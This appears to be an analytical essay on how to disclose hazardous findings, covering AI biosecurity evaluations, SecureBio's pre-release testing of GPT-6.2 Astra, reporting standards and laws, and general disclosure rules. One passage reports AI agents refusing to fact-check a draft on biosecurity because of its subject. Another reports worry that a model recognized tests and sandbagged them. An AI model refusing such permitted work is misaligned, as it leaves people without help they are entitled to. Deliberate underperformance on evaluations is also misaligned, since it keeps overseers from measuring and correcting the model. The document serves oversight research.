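The Forum gives conflicting advice about naming a public model with a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. It recommends naming a model that the public can already use, even if that adds some danger, because outside specialists can then help fix the problem. But it also advises against naming any model with such a serious weakness. The decision should depend partly on whether the developer can still fix the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can update it for everyone, but if it has released the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), no update will reach every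 downloaded copy.

### When an omission gives away the result

Eight of the 18 items in the Forum's scheme may move between tiers depending on what the test found. In footnotes, the Forum adds that evaluators may be vague about the branch of biology or the participants' background if the results are sensitive. Readers who know about this practice can learn something from what is missing, a problem the Forum doesn't discuss.

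Suppose that readers think there is a 20 percent chance that a test found a serious weakness. The developer prints a sample task after every reassuring result and leaves it out after every worrying one. A report without a sample task then gives the result away completely. If the developer also leaves out the task after a quarter of its reassuring results, an omission raises the readers' estimate from 20 percent to

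0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50 percent.

The estimate stays at 20 percent only if the developer omits the task equally often after good and bad results.

An omission reveals little when the developer publishes the overall result anyway. OpenAI had already said publicly that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold, so a missing sample task could hardly reveal that the model was capable. Narrower omissions are riskier. If a report names the branch of biology for three tests but not for the fourth, readers can guess that the fourth had a worrying result, and an attacker has a better idea of what to ask the model about.

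A developer can avoid giving such hints by deciding what to publish before running the test and keeping to that decision, though it will sometimes withhold details that turn out to be harmless. It could also withhold the same items from every report until a fixed date, by which time it should have repaired any weakness.

Developers also leave things out because they are in a hurry or want to protect trade secrets. These omissions make dangerous results harder to spot, but they also help developers hide embarrassing ones.

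### Claims that a model can't do something

Some experts the Forum consulted thought developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. They reasoned that the details are less hazardous if the ability is absent, and that outsiders need to check a claim that a developer uses to show its model is safe. If a test shows the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer could publish the overall risk level and keep most other details private.

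The need for checking is the better reason. A developer that wrongly says its model is harmless may release it without enough protection, whereas wrongly saying it is dangerous leads to unneeded safeguards. The argument that the details are less hazardous holds only if the model is in fact harmless. If the testers missed an ability, they may have published dangerous questions believing no model could answer them, and a later model may be able to. Developers can reduce this risk by disclosing how hard they tested the model, and with what tools, while withholding the most hazardous questions.

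According to the passage Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without safeguards and try to draw out sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness" at coming up with new threats, but withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

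OpenAI's reason is plausible, since a model that usually fails might still produce one dangerous idea, and an expert's comments on the failures could be hazardous too. But readers can't learn from the verdict alone how many attempts the experts made or how close the model came. OpenAI had also told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled biologist could get from the model with more effort.

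A model may also do worse on a test than it could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz worried that it might have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on the biological tests, though more because of a general concern about sandbagging than because of the scores. Publishing the questions wouldn't settle this. Outsiders would need access to the model to test it in other ways.

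### A weakness found before release

SecureBio, the organization that helped reanalyze the beginners' trial, had that kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how it found a gap in the model's safeguards, told OpenAI, tested the repair and then published an account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio receives access to the model |
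| October 30 | SecureBio delivers its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | SecureBio receives updated versions that are candidates for launch |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its summary |

GPT-6.2 Astra had two layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers could block requests that the model would have answered. SecureBio checked each layer by testing versions of the model with different combinations of safeguards. One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone get around the screening of DNA orders, which the Paraphrase Project also examined.

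| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused on this benchmark |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, as in the released product | 100% |

The 2.1 percent was a surprise because earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this benchmark with their classifiers off. Every version with full safeguards blocked all the requests throughout testing, so ordinary users were never exposed. But SecureBio pointed out that the model's own refusals would be the only protection left if someone tricked the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for trusted researchers.

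Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers can get one dangerous request in 100 past the classifiers. With the first version of the model as the second layer, about 98 of every 10,000 requests would get through both layers. With the updated version, none would if the model refused every request, but no test can establish that it does. A model that refuses all 100 requests in a test could still fail on up to about 3 percent of similar ones (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), which would let through about three in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the two layers fail independently, but a technique that gets past the classifiers might also work on the model.

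The refusal rate also doesn't measure how harmful each answer is. In some cases the first version steered a request toward harmless material before helping. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, although the help might still be useful to someone with a harmful aim.

The disclosure went well partly because OpenAI hadn't released the model yet, so no attacker could use the weakness while the company worked on it. It also helped that OpenAI could make the whole repair itself, whereas the Paraphrase Project had needed many organizations to act. By the time SecureBio told the public in its summary that the protection had lapsed, attackers could no longer exploit the lapse. Other developers learned that a safeguard that worked in one model can be missing from the next, so they have reason to test each layer again before every release.

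However, OpenAI launched the model four days after the final report, which would have left little time to deal with a problem that SecureBio found in the final week.

### The virology scores

SecureBio also tested the model's knowledge. With its classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts. (Epoch AI gave the expert score as 22.1 percent in 2025.) The experts were virologists who answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. The model scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead.

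GPT-6.2 Astra's score was about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's and close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, but worse on one about molecular biology and another about highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio called these changes mixed, with no distinct step up in biological capability.

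The scores exclude any question that the model refused to answer. They estimate the model's knowledge, but the public would use a version that blocks many such questions. They also don't measure whether a person could act on the answers, which the beginners' trial was meant to test.

### What SecureBio leaves out

In its summary, SecureBio describes its tests by purpose and gives overall scores. It has also published its policy on what to withhold and a longer technical report on its results and methods. SecureBio removes material that its own refusal benchmark treats as too dangerous for a model to provide, or that advisers from universities, civil society and governments consider hazardous. It doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests, and it keeps a reserve of tasks that no outside organization sees. Developers get only overall scores, so they can't adjust a model to pass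 particular questions.

Because of these restrictions, a reader can't tell whether the rise from 2.1 to 100 percent after the repair means that OpenAI had restored the model's general tendency to refuse, or only that the model had learned to refuse requests that looked like the ones in the test. SecureBio routinely compares models' performance on its reserve tasks and its other tasks to detect this sort of mismatch. An outsider who can't see either set has to rely on SecureBio to find it.

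### The critics' case

Many test results come from the developers themselves. In 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers and concluded that it could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust." Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently not published whether they ran such tests. Anthropic had published the most, but Epoch AI still couldn't interpret one of the company's most important results.

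That result came from a trial that measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic would have considered the added risk significant if people using the model scored five times as high. That would be 125 percent, which is impossible if the maximum is 100. The scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic hadn't said so. Disclosing the maximum score wouldn't have helped an attacker, and without it readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

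Epoch AI accepted that some details were too dangerous to publish, but objected that developers also left out harmless ones, such as who had carried out the red-teaming. It pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little or to report less danger than they find, because a dangerous result brings extra safety work. Even so, it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, which takes less evidence than claiming that it was.

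Epoch AI itself withholds information about safeguards from the public database of 1,196 models described in its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. Withholding this information is consistent with Epoch AI's criticism, because a list of powerful models that lack safeguards would help an attacker choose one.

Even if a developer published every test question and answer, readers still wouldn't know how a score translates into a chance of harm. That gap is the main subject of a review announced in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* by Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has long worked on biodefense. Safeguards against attackers can also slow down safety researchers. When Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in a draft, nearly every model refused at some point because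 of the subject, so Turner did the checking by hand.

Withheld evidence can also change an expert's judgment. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR wrote that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report concerned misaligned models rather than biology.

### A reporting standard with attestation

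McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) responded to these criticisms with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria. A report should explain what threat a test is about, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they used, and how people scored on the same questions. It should also give the developer's conclusions, any notable disagreement about them, and how much time the developer had to interpret the results before launch. For each criterion, a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing.

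Under one criterion, developers should state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which beginners score 60 percent. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60 percent probably lacks the ability. A model that scores higher may or may not have it and needs more testing. Applying this criterion would reveal gaps such as the missing threshold for the simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

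Another criterion is that developers include a sample question and answer. They can black out the name of a pathogen or whole steps of a procedure, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is.

STREAM relies on attestation for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer loses no points for withholding them if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report. A developer that merely calls the evidence "sensitive" and shows it to nobody doesn't get the credit.

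How much an attestation is worth depends on how readily the independent party would refuse to give one. Suppose that readers think a developer's safety claim has an 80 percent chance of being right. A careful reviewer would endorse 95 percent of correct claims and 20 percent of wrong ones. After that reviewer's endorsement, the chance that the claim is right rises to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95 percent.

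If the reviewer endorses everything, the chance stays at 80 percent. Readers therefore need to know what the reviewer saw and whether it has ever refused an endorsement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, counting how many of the applicable criteria each report met at least partly for a given test. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro no more than 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the scores are a baseline and don't show whether developers will follow it. McCaslin and colleagues had tried to leave out any criterion that would require a dangerous disclosure, so the scores do support Epoch AI's complaint that harmless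 information was missing.

A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe or even that the tests were good. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could earn every point by describing a badly flawed test in full, though the description would at least let readers see the flaws. They also warn about developers that report only the results of tests with every safeguard switched on. Such a report on GPT-6.2 Astra would have shown a refusal rate of 100 percent throughout and missed the weakness that SecureBio found.

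### Rules for evaluators

An outside evaluation isn't reassuring if the developer controls what the evaluator publishes. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers the relationship between evaluators and developers. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard to its own work. It chooses its own methods and controls its public report. It discloses whether a developer has paid for an assessment and refuses any payment that depends on the result.

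Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes them look bad. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions, so readers can judge how far to rely on what remains. If it included this statement only after bad results, attackers could take the statement as a hint, which is a good reason to include one in every report.

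There is some evidence that SecureBio publishes unwelcome results. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* stated that the OpenAI model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. The 2.1 percent figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was no better for OpenAI's reputation, but by the time it appeared, SecureBio could also report the repair.

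SecureBio still depends on developers to let it test their models before release. A company that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it without censoring its findings. SecureBio also judges for itself whether its assessments meet the AEF-1 standard. Evaluators would depend less on companies' goodwill if a rule gave them a right of access, or if an outside body checked whether they follow the standard.

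In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organization GovAI recommends that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how easily people can bypass them. Companies would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, which would help people in Turner's position.

GovAI wants a separate report for each major way that a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. For example, a single refusal rate of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been accurate for the public product, but readers could not have learned from it what could happen if OpenAI gave trusted researchers the first version without classifiers.

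### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission cites lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. The AI Office receives the full text, except for anything that national security law requires a developer to remove.

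Signatories disclose less to the public. They publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and it describes the test results and safeguards in general terms. They may leave out details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In that report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Those risks include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

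SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law doesn't routinely require them to send it the unredacted version of a public report.

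| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A summary of the results and safeguards, where needed | A report at release, with a summary of the risk assessment from large developers |
| What developers may remove | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
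| Whether they must explain redactions | The Code doesn't require an explanation of each one | Yes, as far as safety allows |
| Who normally sees the full version | The AI Office | The developer, which must keep it for five years |

The European arrangement makes it more likely that an official will notice when a public summary is misleading. The Californian one gives the public a better idea of what is missing and preserves the evidence in case investigators want it later. Neither lets neighbors, scientists or other developers see withheld test results, so these groups depend on officials having the time and expertise to read the results critically.

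Even the full reports may be hard to judge. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the current requirements leave developers considerable freedom in how they test for biological risks and report the results. Developers use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their models. It also has little information about how companies respond when they discover a new danger. GovAI makes nine recommendations for these problems and gives priority to testing the model versions that developers offer through trusted-access programs.

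SecureBio says that it and GovAI belong to a group of organizations, led by FAR.AI, with a three-year contract to help the AI Office monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SecureBio will supply existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones for threats that current tests don't cover. Officials will then be able to compare a developer's figures with results from tests the developer didn't design. But some of the same organizations help write the reporting standards, test models for the companies and advise the regulator, so the Office will also need reviewers who had no part in designing the tests.

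## Which rules for handling dangerous findings work across fields?

Biologists, grid operators and AI developers answer to different authorities, but the rules proposed for handling their findings overlap. Seven of those rules make sense wherever a finding could lead to physical harm. Each is already part of a law, a standard or a committee's procedures, and each can go wrong.

### Decide before the test what it will produce and who will see it

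By the time journals received the bird-flu papers in 2011, nobody could control who had copies. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues urged scientists to consider before starting an experiment whether it might produce hazardous information. In one of their cases, researchers in Australia who were trying to control mouse populations altered a mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people argued about whether the researchers should have published the result in 2001. Another group at the same institution thought the researchers could have predicted the result and shouldn't have tried the experiment.

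A public argument over a finished result can also create an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues note that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program.

The US government now requires scientists with federal funding to make such predictions. Under a policy issued on July 20, 2026 (United States Government, 2026), a lead scientist applying for funding must state in writing whether the work could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread. If it could, the scientist and a review panel at the institution analyze the risks and benefits before applying. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan for limiting the risks, which can cover laboratory access, data security and advance notice to journals. An independent federal body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The policy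 counts information hazards as harms, so the body could object to the knowledge an experiment would produce as well as to the organism it would create. If funded work unexpectedly turns into prohibited research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

Earlier US rules applied to a list of organisms, and Lewis and colleagues pointed out that hazardous work could easily fall outside it. The 2026 policy closes that gap by covering any biological agent if the consequences could be serious enough, but scientists now find it harder to tell in advance whether their work is covered. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks this policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's coauthors, sees it as an attempt to discourage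 all research on infectious disease.

Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 were still on hold when the policy came out. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy isn't meant to impede research or publication. But NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the pause in place until the agency had its own rules for carrying out the policy.

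The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. It encourages institutions without federal money to follow its procedures but doesn't require them to. A company could probably repeat the Paraphrase Project, which redesigned proteins on computers, without any of these reviews.

Planning who will read a study can be much simpler outside biology. If FERC's staff had known from the start that utilities would see their grid study, they might have written a version that was safer to share.

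### Produce no more hazardous detail than the question needs

Piers Millett of IBBIS, the nonprofit that guards the Paraphrase Project's data, advised people who find a weakness in DNA-order screening to take as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard (*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, 2024). Someone who can show on a computer that the software would miss an order shouldn't go on to obtain the DNA. Having it may be a crime, and a working demonstration can teach an attacker more than the warning would. If further steps are needed, Millett would leave them to professional threat assessors working under strict security, perhaps with a weakened version of the organism.

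Testers can apply this rule by stating in the test plan when they will stop. One confirmed failure may be enough for an owner to decide whether to replace a device, but to find out whether a repair works, the testers will have to keep the method and try it again. Proxy tasks serve the same purpose in biology and AI.

Millett also wants testers to get the consent of whoever makes or operates the screening tool. Otherwise the operator could mistake the test for an attack, and the tester could fall under laws on weapons of mass destruction, which are very different from the laws on hacking. But a supplier that knows the date of a test will probably be more careful that day. A supplier can avoid this advance warning by agreeing to tests at any time during the year.

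This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how much detail is enough. An owner may dismiss a warning without a demonstration, and a tester who stops early may misjudge the danger. Lewis and colleagues thought uncertainty about a hazard was usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a serious danger does more harm than overestimating it. They also thought information that reduces the uncertainty was very valuable. An evaluator may therefore be right to run one more test if the purpose is to find out how dangerous the weakness is, rather than to make the demonstration more impressive.

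### Tell those who can repair first, and set a deadline

Coordinated disclosure is best established in software. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a vendor should receive reports of weaknesses and tell users about remedies. It sets no fixed date for publication, but 90 days became a common limit after Google's Project Zero team adopted it. CISA also handles reports about industrial equipment. Its policy, quoted by Millett, is that it "may disclose vulnerabilities as early as 45 days" after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists.

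A disclosure deadline pressures a vendor to have a remedy ready by the day customers learn of the weakness. Some companies also offer rewards for private reports, and Google has paid more than $31,000 for certain kinds. Makers of DNA-screening tools have far less money, so people who find flaws in their products can expect little more than thanks.

When no repair exists, the publication deadline is the day attackers find out about the flaw. In the timing model, the plant with a five-year repair and slow rediscovery was exposed for an average of 0.6 years if only the repairers knew. If the evaluator published after 90 days and the repair still took five years, that would rise to almost 4.8 years. The threat of publication also puts much less pressure on the vendor, who can't speed up a repair that nobody knows how to make.

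Millett thinks a countdown could work for an ordinary software bug in a screening tool, but perhaps not for a flaw that would let someone buy dangerous DNA. Such a flaw may have no patch, or none within the usual time.

An evaluator can still set other deadlines, such as two weeks for the vendor to reply, a month to tell customers how to protect themselves, and three months to show a regulator a plan. If the vendor misses one, the evaluator tells the regulator, and then perhaps the public, that the weakness exists and what to do about it, but not how to exploit it. This keeps some pressure on the vendor without giving attackers the most useful information. The pressure is weaker than full publication would create, and it depends on a regulator that will act.

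### Split the finding by layer and audience

Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify the exceptions. Officials can mark a document paragraph by paragraph, which lets them restrict only the sensitive parts. The government uses a lighter category, controlled unclassified information, for sensitive material that doesn't qualify as a national secret. Tiered access, as in the schemes of IBBIS and the Frontier Model Forum, allows finer distinctions.

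Officials tend to restrict too much. Swire found that repeated studies had reached this conclusion about a wide range of national security information. Hathaway (2021) attributes over-classification to the millions of people who have to make split-second decisions about documents in their daily jobs.

A tiered scheme needs someone whose job is to get the information to each group and who will have to explain any delay, because permission to share isn't enough. After 2001, Congress removed several legal barriers between American agencies and told them to exchange security information. *Share and Share Alike*, an article in the George Washington Law Review, argues that the results were disappointing because agencies still had little to gain from cooperating.

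Joining a restricted group can also silence people who used to speak freely. In *Transparency in Jeopardy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Swire reviewed a book on government secrecy by Alasdair Roberts, who observed that "transparency within the network is matched by opacity without." Cities and states that worked with the federal government on homeland security had to accept strict limits on what they could release under their own laws, so receiving more information could lead a city to tell its residents less. The chemical-plant rules of 1999 had a similar effect on local officials. The simplest remedy is to write the public version first, so that everyone who receives the restricted version knows what they may still say.

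A restriction that covers everyone can also hide a mistake. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralize. For that reason, they published without the toxin's genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. If a few vetted laboratories had received the sequence at the start, they could have found the error sooner without the sequence being made public.

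### Let someone other than the embarrassed party decide what is sensitive

The owner of a faulty system usually knows the most about it and has the most to lose when other people find out. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes Swire's 2006 article of that name, which separates two motives for disclosing or withholding information. The security motive is to make the system safer, and the competitive motive is to help the organization against its rivals. The two are largely independent, so a company can have a good commercial reason to hide information that would make everyone safer if it were public.

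In an example from Swire's 2001 draft, revealing a detail would cost a software company $100 in extra security work but save each of its 100 customers $10, for a net gain of $900. Customers in a competitive market could insist on disclosure, but a monopolist can refuse because its customers can't switch to a competitor. It can also tell them that it is refusing for the sake of security.

Government agencies have reputations and budgets to protect, and scientists compete with one another. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case that called it unethical to hold back competitors' research for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

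An owner with either motive can use the same words, so an outsider has to look at how the owner behaves. For example, the outsider can check whether the owner also withholds this kind of detail when the news is good. A utility that publishes the model number of every device that passes a test can't easily argue that the model number of the one that failed is a secret.

The usual safeguard is an independent reviewer. Under the 2026 US policy on biology, the federal review body must name its members and confirm they have no conflicts of interest. AI developers can use attestation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for secure facilities where third parties can audit AI systems without exposing the developer's intellectual property.

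A reviewer who is independent of the owner can still be biased. A security agency that will be blamed for any leak may favor secrecy as strongly as the owner does. In a small field, the only qualified reviewers may be the owner's former colleagues or competitors. It helps to include someone who would suffer if the weakness went unfixed, such as a customer or a local fire chief.

### Don't let the least cautious person decide for everyone

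Several people often know about the same weakness, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes harmful publication likely even if everyone means well.

In their model, each person estimates the value of publishing, and the estimate is off by a random amount. Someone publishes if the estimate comes out positive. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful publication as beneficial, then the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

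1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose publishing would do one unit of net harm and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Then *p* is about 16 percent. The table compares the outcomes when anyone can publish and when they vote.

| People who know | Chance that someone publishes | Chance that a majority favors publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
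| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

When any one of nine people can act alone, the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate of the value of acting, which is usually too high. Taking a vote makes the decision depend on the middle estimate instead, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If publishing would do one unit of good and any of five people can block it, the chance that somebody blocks it is also 58 percent. Adding approvals is therefore a poor solution. Under the 2026 US policy, a potentially dangerous project has to satisfy the scientist, the institution's panel, the independent body and the funding agency. If these four judged independently and were no more accurate than the people in the example, they would stop about half of the projects worth one unit. In practice they read the same documents, so their errors will be similar and the figure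 should be lower. Shared errors also weaken the case for voting, because a majority can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity," under which people act alone less often, by enough to offset the effect. People could discuss the decision, vote, or leave it to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety, and scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. If discussion would spread the secret, each person can imagine how the others would vote, or set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, four people who can't communicate should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than one unit, instead of more than zero.

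Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, raises a serious objection to all this. Most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a vote could include the people affected. They also concede that conformity makes matters worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act.

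That concession is a good guide to when the rule applies. Scientists build careers on publishing, so they have reason to check their enthusiasm against other people's judgment. Employees of a company that has ignored a dangerous fault for years have a career reason to stay quiet, so a vote among insiders would mostly protect the company.

### Set a date to reconsider

A finding becomes less dangerous when someone repairs the weakness it describes, and more dangerous when a technique attackers need becomes cheap. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise forecasting the hazard as well as judging it at publication.

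Swire wanted an expiry date on laws that make companies tell people when their personal data leaks, because lawmakers were still learning how to write these laws and would be forced to review them. Meanwhile, companies would report lesser leaks to an agency, which would gather evidence for that review. The US policy on biology requires institutions to check each approved project's safety plan at least once a year, and the White House science office to review the whole policy at least every four years. Four years is a long time at the current pace of AI, though the policy also sets up a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

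Setting a deadline for a policy doesn't ensure that it will be met. In May 2025, the White House ordered new restrictions on dangerous biological research within a few months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a policy. The policy didn't appear until July 2026, and projects that had been paused stayed paused in the meantime.

A restriction with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, while one with a review date continues unless someone lifts it. An expiry date suits a weakness that the owner can repair, because it gives the owner a reason to finish the repair. A review date is safer for a weakness with no known repair, but someone has to be responsible for carrying out the review. In either case, an evaluator in doubt should release the narrower version first and more later.

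### Should a good defense need secrets at all?

All seven rules are based on the assumption that secrecy can protect people, but cryptographers have long warned against relying on it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system, as long as the key stayed secret. Programmers have applied his principle widely. Swire noted that the structure of firewalls, packaged software and encryption is well known, and only the passwords and keys are hidden.

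The principle works because an owner can replace a stolen key the same day, whereas a new design could take years. Owners of physical equipment can apply the same reasoning by asking what they would have to change if a given fact leaked.

Mass-produced devices should pass this test. Attackers can buy and study them, so the manufacturer should assume that the design is known and let each customer set and replace the secret part. The master-key locks Blaze studied fail the test because replacing the secret part means changing locks all over the building.

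Other physical facts can't be changed the way a key can. A utility can't move its most important substation after a map leaks, and a town can't replace its residents' immune systems. Alarms and screening tools are in between, since their owners can change some settings but not the basic method of detection. Swire gave further reasons why openness helps physical defenses less. Outsiders are more likely to find a bug the owner missed in millions of lines of code than a flaw the owner missed in a wall, and a military base doesn't have thousands of business partners who need to know how it works. Banks, for example, keep their vault designs secret.

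Under Kerckhoffs's principle, engineers should design systems that would stay secure even if their workings were disclosed. That doesn't mean they should disclose the weaknesses of a system that wouldn't. A chemical company with badly designed controls should replace them, but it may have good reason to keep their flaws secret until it does.

### An invented case: a flaw in a valve controller

Suppose a city water utility plans to test the controllers that open and close its valves. About 600 utilities use the same product. Before starting, the manager writes down the question the test should answer, whether an unauthorized person could move a valve. The manager also names the four people who will see the full results and drafts the headings of a public notice, which the utility will publish regardless of the result. With the manufacturer's consent, the testers work on a spare controller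 attached to an empty pipe.

On the third day they find that the answer is yes. They confirm it once and stop, without building a tool that would work on other utilities' equipment or calculating which valves would do the most harm to the city. The utility's engineers will need that calculation to plan their protection, but they can keep it in a separate document that never leaves the building.

The manufacturer replies promptly and expects to have a software update in ten weeks. Unfortunately, 200 of the 600 utilities own an older version that can't take the update, and replacing those controllers will take two years. A single 90-day deadline would suit the first 400 utilities but leave the others exposed. The utility, the manufacturer and CISA therefore agree on a schedule:

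| Time | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | The manufacturer and CISA | The full finding |
| Day 10 | All 600 utilities, privately | The affected versions, and how to disconnect them from outside networks |
| Day 100 | The public | That the product had a weakness, what utilities have done, and what to do if the water supply fails |
| Month 12 | State regulators | How many old controllers remain |
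| Month 24 | Other controller manufacturers and researchers | The technical report, unless the group votes to keep it closed |

The notice to 600 utilities probably won't stay private. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of at least one leak in three months would be more than 80 percent. So the notice contains the protective steps but not the method, and the group agrees to go public early if anyone sees an attack or a leak.

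Disconnecting the controllers has a drawback, as disconnecting the Symbiq pump did. Staff have to drive out and operate valves by hand, which is slow in an emergency. Each utility has to weigh this for itself, and a small one with two operators may need help from its neighbors.

The manufacturer, which is bidding for a large contract, then asks to keep its product's name out of the public notice for security reasons. A reviewer from the state drinking-water agency, who has no stake in the sale, notes that the company's advertisements name the cities that use the product. The reviewer decides that the notice will name the product but not the versions that can't take the update, because the owners of those versions already know and an attacker would find the information useful for two years.

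One of the testers wants to present the method at a conference in month four. The utility, the manufacturer, CISA, the state agency and a representative of the other utilities each have one vote, and they reject the request four to one. They also agree in writing that if the manufacturer misses its deadlines and the regulator does nothing, the tester may tell the public that the weakness exists and how to guard against it.

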